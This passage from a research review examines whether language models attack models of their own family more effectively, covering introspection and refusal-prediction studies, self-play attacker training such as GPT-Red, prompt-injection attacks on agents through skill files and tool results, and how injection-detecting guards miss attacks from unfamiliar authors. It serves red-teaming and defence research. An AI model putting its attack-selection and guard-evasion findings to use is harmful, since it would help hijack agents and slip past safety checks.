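This is the same two-by-two design that isolates a family effect in attacks, and the formula for g gives 0.61, an odds ratio of about 1.8. Differences in general ability cannot explain the result, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. More training data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

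In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on answers from a Claude model. GPT-4o's predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although the extra training had included no questions about the model itself. They suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then identifies the property it was asked about.

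An attacker with this ability might be able to rank candidate messages before sending any of them. But the study's other results make a large advantage in jailbreaking unlikely. Before the fine-tuning, models predicted their own answers about as accurately as they would have by always guessing the most common one, and ordinary attackers haven't had this training. Models also failed to predict features of their longer answers, such as the main character of a story they would write, and harmful answers are usually long.

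In the task most like a jailbreak, models predicted whether hints or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answer. Llama had no advantage in predicting its own reaction. Its accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o predicting Llama. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### Self-knowledge or similarity

A model could also predict itself well simply because no other model resembles it as closely. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this in 21 open-weight models, without fine-tuning them. They asked each model which of two sentences was better English. They then checked whether its answers matched the probabilities it assigned to the sentences better than those assigned by a very similar model, such as one that differed only in its random seed.

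Models that were more alike predicted each other better, but a model predicted itself no better than that similarity would explain. This held on four sets of 1,000 word-prediction questions and among the largest models. The tests covered grammar and word choice, so they do not rule out self-knowledge about refusals, but they show that a test for self-knowledge must control for similarity between models. A cross-family comparison like the one between Llama and GPT-4o cannot distinguish self-knowledge from ordinary similarity.

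A separate test had a similar result. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could using the same amount of computation or less. They asked four GPT and Gemini models to judge whether their temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, was high or low. The models did no better on their own sentences than on other models'. They mostly judged by style, and nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence. However, this is weak evidence about knowledge in the weights, because temperature is applied to the model's output and is not stored in the weights.

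Results from 2026 are mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested models without fine-tuning them for self-prediction. The tasks included predicting a particular word of an answer and identifying which of five versions of a question had produced an answer. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But the comparison used the average of the other models and did not adjust for similarity, so the objection from the grammar study also applies.

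Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined two kinds of positive result. In one, models had learned to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' internal activity. They found that the labels could be predicted from the input alone. On a task about conflicts between a model's knowledge and its prompt, Llama 3 70B predicted the labels with 46% accuracy, while a simple classifier given only the names involved reached 50%.

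The other result, from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), is that Claude models sometimes noticed when researchers altered their internal activity. Singh and colleagues could not test those models, but they found that four open-weight models often mistook an unusual prompt for such an alteration. The open-weight models may have detected that something was odd without having access to the cause, and an attacker would need more specific information than that.

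Singh and colleagues also require a model to represent its internal states as its own, which is stricter than this question needs, because a model that merely simulated its reactions could still use the results to attack a copy. They accept that the findings in *Looking Inward* are compatible with such simulation, and its results would count as information an outsider lacks. Whether models have any such information without special training was still open in October 2026, when *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) proposed the same remedy as before, which is to train a different model to make the predictions and compare the results.

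### Predicting refusals

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) is more closely related to jailbreaking than the research above. Four models read 300 requests, each in three wordings, and predicted whether they would refuse. A fresh session of the same model then received each request. The table gives the accuracy of the predictions, grouped by how often the model refused each request.

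| Model | All requests | Refused 0–20% of the time | Refused 20–40% | Refused 60–80% | Refused 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 98.8% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 93.8% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 96.4% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 68.7% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 98.9% |

The overall accuracy figures are high, but most of the requests were easy to classify. Gondil sorted them into five levels of harm and reports refusal rates of 0.3% for the middle level and 57% for the next one up. If the models answered everything milder and refused everything worse, a rule that predicted refusal for the top two levels and compliance for the rest would be right about 93% of the time, without any information about the particular model. Gondil did not ask an outside model to predict the same refusals, so the accuracy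 could come entirely from general knowledge of what assistants refuse.

Sonnet 4 predicted 60 refusals that did not happen and missed only 3 that did. Its errors were most common on requests that Gondil had labelled "likely harmful". It therefore mispredicted its own behaviour most often on harmful requests that it would answer, which are the ones an attacker is looking for. GPT-5.2's errors were more balanced, but it gave the highest confidence rating to 80% of its wrong predictions.

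All the requests were plain. Predicting that a fresh session will refuse a harmful request is much easier than predicting which disguise would get the request past the refusal. The low accuracy on requests with mixed outcomes suggests that models would find the second task difficult.

### What it is worth to know the target

An attacker can know a target's weak points without self-knowledge. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, measured what an attacker gains from knowing which of five models it is attacking. They reanalysed released records of attacks that hid harmful instructions in an agent's skill file, a set of directions the agent loads for a task. Their attacker was a selection rule, not a language model. It chose among up to six fixed attack templates based on which had worked in half of the recorded runs, and was scored on the other half.

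| What the attacker uses | Successful attempts, averaged over the five models |
|---|---|
| The same template every time | 70.3% |
| The template that worked best across all models | 70.2% |
| The template that worked best on the model it faces | 80.6% |

Knowing the target seems to raise average attack success by about 10 points, but about four-fifths of that gain came from GPT-5.4 mini, where success rose from 53.9% to 95.7%. The choice of template did not change for two of the models, and success against GPT-4o fell slightly.

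The compared runs also differed in more than the template. Overall, attacks succeeded in 70% of multi-turn runs and 23% of single-turn runs, so an uneven mix of the two could create a gain or hide one. Bhatti and Vaddina therefore compared the templates only within the same run configuration and mode. The gain was 15.0 points when every group counted equally, but 2.0 points, with an interval that included zero, when larger groups counted more. It is unclear from the matched data whether knowing the target raised success at all.

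After matching, GPT-5.4 still openly recognised the planted instructions less often with the template chosen for it (3.0% of runs) than with the usual template (22.6%). The drop was almost the same under both weightings, and a search using a fixed word list, independent of the judge's verdicts, also found it. Target-specific information can therefore change how a model reacts even when its effect on attack success is uncertain.

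This attacker had only the target's identity and a record of earlier attacks, both of which an outsider could use just as well. If an experiment told a copy of the target which model it was attacking but didn't tell the outsider, the copy might do better because of that information. The researchers could then mistake this advantage for knowledge in the copy's weights.

### An experiment with matched information

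A test for knowledge in the weights would start with two equally capable models from different families, A and B. Copies of each model would attack both models, which gives the four cells needed to estimate g. The attackers should have their refusals removed, and a trial against a third model should confirm that they attack about equally well. Each attacker would write one message per goal without seeing the target's answer, because attackers in separate conversations would soon have different information. One unrelated judge would score every answer.

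The researchers would then vary what the attackers know. In half of the runs, both attackers would receive the same transcript, showing a third model's failed attacks on the target and some of the target's reasoning. In the other half, neither would receive a transcript. The researchers would independently vary whether the instructions name the target. When they do, a copy of the target would also be told that it is attacking itself.

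Telling the attacker which model it is attacking helps to separate self-knowledge from shared weaknesses. If a copy of the target naturally writes in a way the target handles badly, it will do so whether or not it knows which model it is attacking. To use information about itself, though, it has to know that the information applies to the target. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the copy's lead over the outsider.

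| Source of the lead | Target unnamed, no transcript | Target named, no transcript | Target named, same transcript for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weaknesses | Present | About the same | Probably smaller |
| Knowledge in the weights | Little or none | Appears | Probably smaller |
| Public facts | None | Appears if the copy has learned more about the target | Probably smaller |
| Session access | None | None | None, because both attackers improve |

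If a copy outperformed an outsider only when given the transcript, that would suggest the copy understands the target's reasoning better. Giving both attackers the same summary of published attacks on the target would remove most of the difference in their knowledge of public facts. The comparison between named and unnamed targets is best made without a transcript, because a copy might recognise its own writing in one and work out which model it is attacking.

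Such an experiment would need a fair number of goals. With 200 goals per cell and success rates like those in the second invented example, each estimate of g would have a standard error of about 0.15, and the difference between the named and unnamed conditions would have a standard error of about 0.22. The experiment would then have a slightly more than 80% chance of detecting a naming effect of 0.64, but would usually miss an effect of 0.32.

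A twin of the target, trained on the same data in the same way but from a different random seed, would be a better outside attacker than a model from another family. It would match the target in ability, knowledge of public facts and refusal data. Chang and colleagues found that such twins still differ in which jailbreaks work on them. But developers rarely train large models twice, and the one-billion-parameter models in that study are probably too small to write good attacks.

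Small models could still take part in a less demanding version of the test, in which they predict whether attacks will work instead of writing them. Each model would read a fixed set of jailbreak messages and predict which would work on itself and which on its twin. If models predicted their own failures no better than their twins predicted them, self-knowledge would be unlikely to produce better attacks. A positive result would be less decisive, because a model might recognize the messages that work on it without being able to write them.

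## Attackers and defences trained within one family

In most of the studies so far, the target did not change during the attack. Developers now also train attackers and use their attacks to make the next model more robust, often with both models from one family. The attacker and target are then connected by family and also because one has trained against the other. This training can change the success rate a great deal, and evaluators who ignore it may attribute the change to relatedness.

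### How self-play works

Self-play trains an attacker and a target together, so that each gets harder practice as the other improves. Researchers usually call the target in such a pair the defender. Both start as ordinary language models, sometimes as copies of the same one. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the self-play that OpenAI used to train an attacker of that name. A round goes roughly like this:

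1. The training program picks a task for the defender, such as answering a question from search results, and a harmful goal for the attacker.
2. The attacker writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises it.
3. The attacker submits a final version. The program checks that it keeps to the rules, for example by changing only the one document the attacker may edit. An invalid attack earns nothing.
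4. The defender meets the final attack in the middle of its task.
5. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieves the harmful goal. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing its task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates the weights of both models, which makes the rewarded behaviour more likely, and a new round begins.

The defender has to finish its task because otherwise a model that refused everything would win every round. For jailbreaks, a rubric measures how close the defender's answer is to the most harmful answer possible. A higher score raises the attacker's reward and lowers the defender's.

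The reward depends only on what works against the current defender. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, gives the arithmetic for a widely used training method. The attacker writes 16 attacks for one goal, each of which gets a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Each attack then receives a training weight:

weight = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

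If 4 of the 16 attacks succeed, each success has a weight of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update makes the successful wordings more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every weight is zero and that goal contributes nothing to the update. An attack that would break a different model counts as a failure if this defender resists it, so training makes the attacker less likely to produce it.

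When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, it improved mainly against the defender it was training on, did worse against others and was more likely to settle on a single style of attack. They also trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders and tried the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. Many did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

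### Why the training attacker flatters the defender

The defender also specialises, because it learns to resist the attacks it is trained on, and these all come from one attacker that produces some kinds of attack more than others. The invented figures below show the share of goals on which two attackers succeed before and after a developer trains the defender on the related attacker's output.

| Attacker | Before training | After training |
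|---|---|---|
| Related attacker, whose attacks the model trained on | 60% | 6% |
| Unrelated attacker, whose attacks it never saw | 50% | 35% |

Training has prevented nine-tenths of the related attacker's successful attacks and three-tenths of the unrelated attacker's. The results differ because the developer trained the model on the related attacker's output. If the developer had used the unrelated attacker's output instead, that attacker would probably have had the very low score. Someone who saw only the last column could wrongly conclude that being related to the model severely handicaps an attacker.

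Measured robustness also depends on which side trained last. In a smaller self-play experiment by Wallace and colleagues, the attacker's success dipped when the defender learned to resist its current approach and recovered when the attacker found a new one. A measurement taken during a dip would make the defender look safer than one taken a little later.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained it against earlier OpenAI models, up to and including GPT-5.5. The attacker was therefore a fine-tuned copy of one defender and related to others. The training used about as much computing power as OpenAI had used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. Most of the training was on prompt injection, with less on jailbreaks, so the results are stronger evidence about hijacked agents than about harmful answers to users.

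GPT-Red had some success against every model it trained on and found working attacks against all earlier models in the GPT-5 series. The researchers also replayed its training attacks against versions up to GPT-5.2, and the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier versions.

Two comparisons of GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 show what the training added. The first tested attacks on GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition. GPT-5.5 roughly matched human attackers when it could write only one attack without testing it, and did much better once it could query the target and revise. GPT-Red had the highest success rate and stayed ahead of GPT-5.5 at the same number of queries. In the second comparison, both models used the same software to attack a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini, with ten tasks and three runs each. They made similar progress on the easy tasks,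 but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks.

Since GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, its lead over GPT-5.5 must come from the extra training, not a difference in pre-training. But both attackers are related to both targets, so the comparisons cannot show whether attacks work better within a family. GPT-Red may have learned skills that work on any model or weaknesses specific to OpenAI's models.

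The main results include no named target from another developer. The closest is an agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised in a simulation, then achieved all three of its objectives against the real agent, including changing the price of an expensive item. The paper does not specify which model the agent used, and a test on one system does not provide a success rate.

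OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red. The table shows how it did in several tests, grouped by where the attacks came from.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Author of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest saved attacks, and kinds of task left out of training | GPT-Red | Resisted more than half in every group, and up to 89% |
| New attacks, revised after querying GPT-5.6 | GPT-Red | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
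| Attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning | GPT-Red | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Saved attacks from the 2025 competition | People | Resisted all of them, after the correction of one grading error |

In the first three tests, the attacks came from the same model that had supplied the training attacks. The saved attacks are a demanding test in one respect, because GPT-5.6 trained on the less successful half and faced the more successful half. Memorising attacks would help even less in the second test, since GPT-Red could adapt to each answer. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had not trained against GPT-5.6, which favoured the defender. Earlier models in the comparison had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, which OpenAI has used since GPT-5.2.

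The human attacks are better evidence that the improvement extends beyond GPT-Red's own style. But the people who wrote them could not revise them against GPT-5.6, and Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a model can overfit to known attacks and remain vulnerable to an attacker that adapts. An adaptive attacker from another developer would have tested both whether the improvement extends beyond GPT-Red's style and whether it holds when the attacker adapts.

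### One model in both roles, and the loss of variety

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single model to alternate between attacking and defending. The model attacks itself in every round, with the same weights on both sides, so what it learns in one role also changes how it behaves in the other. They reported that this produced more diverse attacks than training against a fixed defender. A plausible reason is that an attack stops working once the defender learns to resist it, so the attacker has to keep looking for others.

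Tava's study suggests that this benefit may be temporary. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small, unrelated model from Microsoft. One run updated the defender after every second attacker update, another kept the defender frozen, and a third updated both models but halved the attacker's learning rate. Diversity is the average distance between numerical representations of attacks on the same goal, divided by its value before training, so 0.5 means that the average distance has halved.

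| | Co-trained defender | Frozen defender | Co-trained, slower attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity after 12 iterations | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity after 24 iterations | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Attacks sharing the most common opening, iterations 21–24 | 83–88% | 80–92% | 62–77% |
| Goals with a success in eight attempts, after 24 iterations | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After 12 iterations, co-training appeared to have preserved nearly all the variety. After 24, it was hardly distinguishable from training against a frozen defender, with a difference of 0.033 and an interval that includes zero. Stopping the experiment halfway would have made co-training look much more effective.

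Each column is a single run, and results varied a lot by chance between runs. The first two set-ups were identical for the first two iterations, yet their diversity differed by 0.16 after them. Three earlier co-trained runs had diversities of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 after 12 iterations, which makes the gap at the halfway point look smaller, although the frozen run was still the lowest. Each defender update was also very small, at about 12 optimisation steps. Training the defender more heavily, or using one model as both attacker and defender, might preserve diversity for longer.

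From the first iteration onwards, successful attacks resembled one another more than attacks in the full set did. New attacks that resembled earlier successes also succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than the rest, even when the defender was frozen. Training probably amplified this small initial preference because it rewarded only success, but Tava did not test this by changing the reward.

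The last row of the table shows that success rates do not reveal the problem. All three attackers ended with a perfect best-of-eight score against the original, untrained defender, but their attacks had become much less varied. A developer who trained a model on those attacks could lower the same attacker's success rate by teaching the model to resist one dominant pattern. This could happen with unrelated models too, but a related attacker could make it worse if it also overlooks the same kinds of attack as the developer.

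Researchers have tried to make attacks more varied by training the attacker against many different defenders or by rewarding variety directly. Wallace and colleagues found that a single defender often led the attacker to settle on a narrow class of attacks, while many different defenders encouraged it to probe each defender. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TROJail*, rewarded variety and raised their diversity score from 0.201 to 0.248, while the success rate on HarmBench goals barely changed (93.8% before, 93.0% after). Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, found that adding such a reward improved one attacker's variety and its success on new goals, but made the training of another collapse.

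### Trained attackers on unseen targets

Papers on trained attackers often report success on "unseen" or "out-of-domain" tests. These terms can refer to new goals or new targets, and a new target may still be from the same model family as the attacker.

Xiong and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B against four targets from 2023 and 2024, then tested each copy on all four. The table gives the share of 200 HarmBench goals on which at least one of three attempts succeeded. Bold marks the target each attacker trained against.

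| Trained against | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | **84.5%** | 85.5% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.3% | **92.0%** | 75.5% | 93.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.3% | 92.0% | **83.8%** | 95.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.3% | 86.3% | 48.0% | **93.8%** |

Three of the four targets are unrelated to the attacker. The fourth, Qwen2.5 7B, is a larger model from the same family. Attackers that had never trained against it still succeeded on 86% to 92% of goals, but they did about as well on Mistral, which is unrelated.

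In the same paper, Xiong and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-3B as the attacker in an older method, AutoDAN-Turbo. Averaged over three sets of goals, its success rate was 61% against its sibling, 67% against Llama, 59% against Mistral and 57% against Gemma. The attacker had no obvious advantage against its sibling, which again hints that the relation had little effect, but ruling out a family effect would require testing an unrelated attacker with the same method.

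The grid allows an estimate of how much attackers specialise in the targets they were trained against. Replacing "same family" in the additive model with "trained against this target" gives a coefficient of 0.65, which means that training against a particular target nearly doubled the odds of success against it (odds ratio about 1.9). The TRACE attackers of He and colleagues showed the same tendency. In a study that trained its attackers only on related models, an effect of this size could easily be mistaken for a family effect.

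*TROJail* also shows that the choice of training target affects an attacker's overall strength as well as its specialisation. The attacker trained against Mistral, an easy target, had an average success rate of only 56% on the other three models across all the goal sets, compared with 85% for the one trained against Gemma. Simple attacks often succeed against an easy target, so training against one puts little pressure on the attacker to learn better ones.

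In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026), Mixtral 8x7B writes the attacks and stays fixed, while a small network learns which harmful request and which tactic to put in its instructions. The researchers trained the network for 10,000 attempts against either Mistral 7B or Llama 3 70B, then used it against the other model without further training. The unseen target is unrelated to the attacker only when the network moves from Mistral 7B to Llama 3 70B, because Mixtral and Mistral 7B come from the same developer.

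With the setting that concentrated most on past successes, the network trained against Llama succeeded in 55.5% of attempts on Mistral, which is 98% of the 56.7% achieved by training against Mistral itself. The network trained against Mistral succeeded in 25.4% of attempts on Llama, only 56% of the 45.0% achieved by training against Llama. The more likely explanation is that tactics learned on a hard target also work on an easy one, and less so the other way round. It is less likely that an attacker from Mistral's family needs no special training to attack Mistral, because the *TROJail* grid has almost the same asymmetry with an attacker unrelated to either model (94% from Llama to Mistral and 54% from Mistral to Llama), although the models' versions and the measures differ.

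How much the network specialised depended on how it learned. Under the same formula, the concentrated setting had an odds ratio of about 1.6 in favour of the training target. A setting that explored more widely had a ratio of almost exactly 1, but its overall success rate was much lower. Even the transferred networks beat random choices of request and tactic, which succeeded in 25.2% of attempts against Mistral and 8.8% against Llama.

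Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA use "out of domain" to mean new goals. They trained Qwen3-8B to attack Gemma 3 12B, Mixtral 8x22B or a copy of itself, using goals such as insults and threats. They then tested it against Qwen3-8B and Gemma on six new goals, mostly involving code. A target could therefore be a copy of the attacker's original weights, and the attacker might already have trained against it.

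Before training, the attacker succeeded in 20.9% of cases on the new goals. The version that did best in validation, which was trained against Gemma, reached 29.4%, and the best version trained against a copy of itself reached 37.8%. Training within the family may have helped, but these averages combine results against the copy and the unrelated target, and the two versions may also have differed in other training settings. Simple programs checked the answers to the new goals, which avoids the problem of related judges. However, these programs are crude, and the one for malware only checks whether the answer contains code.

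### A guard trained on one family's attacks

Specialisation also affects defences outside the target model. Dingeto and Leeney built a guard, a small text classifier that scans the results of an agent's tool calls for planted instructions before the agent reads them. Two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote all 660 attacks in its training data. The researchers then measured how many attacks the guard caught from these two models and from two others that had written none of the training attacks.

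| Author of the attacks | Attacks tested | Caught | 95% interval | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Anthropic models | 133 | 99.2% | 97.7–100% | 1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 269 | 85.5% | 81.4–89.6% | 39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90 | 90.0% | 83.3–95.6% | 9 |

Dingeto and Leeney conclude that the guard detects an attack's content rather than its author's style, because detection fell only modestly for new authors. They are right that a guard that had only learned to recognise Claude's writing would have done far worse. But the share of missed attacks, which matters more to an attacker, was about 19 times higher for GPT-5.4-mini and 13 times higher for Gemini than in the Anthropic sample. These ratios are imprecise because the Anthropic sample had only one miss, but the intervals for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini do not overlap with the Anthropic one.

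Content and style are also hard to separate here. The researchers acknowledge that the attacks share surface features, such as imitation audit-log entries and certain kinds of web address, which a small classifier can detect without much understanding. A favourite phrase or invented company name is both part of an attack's content and a habit of its author. The attackers also worked within one benchmark, with the same definitions of each attack type, so some of the shared content may come from their instructions, and attackers with different instructions might be harder to catch.

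The gap may have causes other than authorship. The three figures come from separate samples, and the Anthropic sample consisted of attacks through four services that the guard had not seen in training. GPT-5.4-mini may also write attacks that are harder to detect. Training another guard on attacks by GPT-5.4-mini and testing both guards on both families would test this. To check whether style affects detection separately from content, one model could reword another's attacks while keeping their aim and details, and detection rates for the two versions could be compared.

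A new type of attack caused a similar loss. When the researchers left one of the three main types out of training, the guard caught 82% to 89% of attacks of that type.

In the paper's most prominent result, the guard cut attack success from about 87% to 11% on scenarios where an attack had previously worked. This held for three targets, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the attacks, so the test covered only one family of attackers. The researchers also replayed the same text with the guard on and off, so the attacker could not adapt to the guard.

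### Holding out attacker families

To test whether a defence works on unseen attackers, a developer has to keep whole attacker families out of the defence's training. Leaving out only individual prompts is a much weaker test, as the table shows.

| Left out of training | What the defence may still recognise |
|---|---|
| Individual prompts | The attacker's wording, tactics and goals |
| Goals or tasks | The attacker's wording and tactics |
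| Types of attack | The attacker's wording |
| One attacker, but not its siblings | Habits that the siblings share |
| A whole attacker family | What attackers of every family have in common |

The exclusion has to cover fine-tuned copies of the held-out family's models, and preferably models distilled from them. It also has to apply when developers choose the final version of the defence and set any detection threshold, because a developer who picks the version that does best against an attacker has in effect trained on that attacker.

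It is better to test a defence against attackers from several held-out families than from one, because a single attacker may be weak or refuse to attack. Leaving out each family in turn also shows whether one family's attacks are generally harder to stop. The held-out attackers should be about as capable as the training attacker, have the same number of queries, and be able to revise their attacks against the finished defence.

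The same outside attackers should be tested on the model before and after its training. A low success rate afterwards could mean that the attackers are weak, but a large drop from a high rate is hard to explain except by better defence. For GPT-5.6, this would mean giving a capable attacker from another developer the same query tool that GPT-Red had, then comparing its success rate against GPT-5.6 with its rate against a GPT model that has not trained on attacks from GPT-Red or its precursors.
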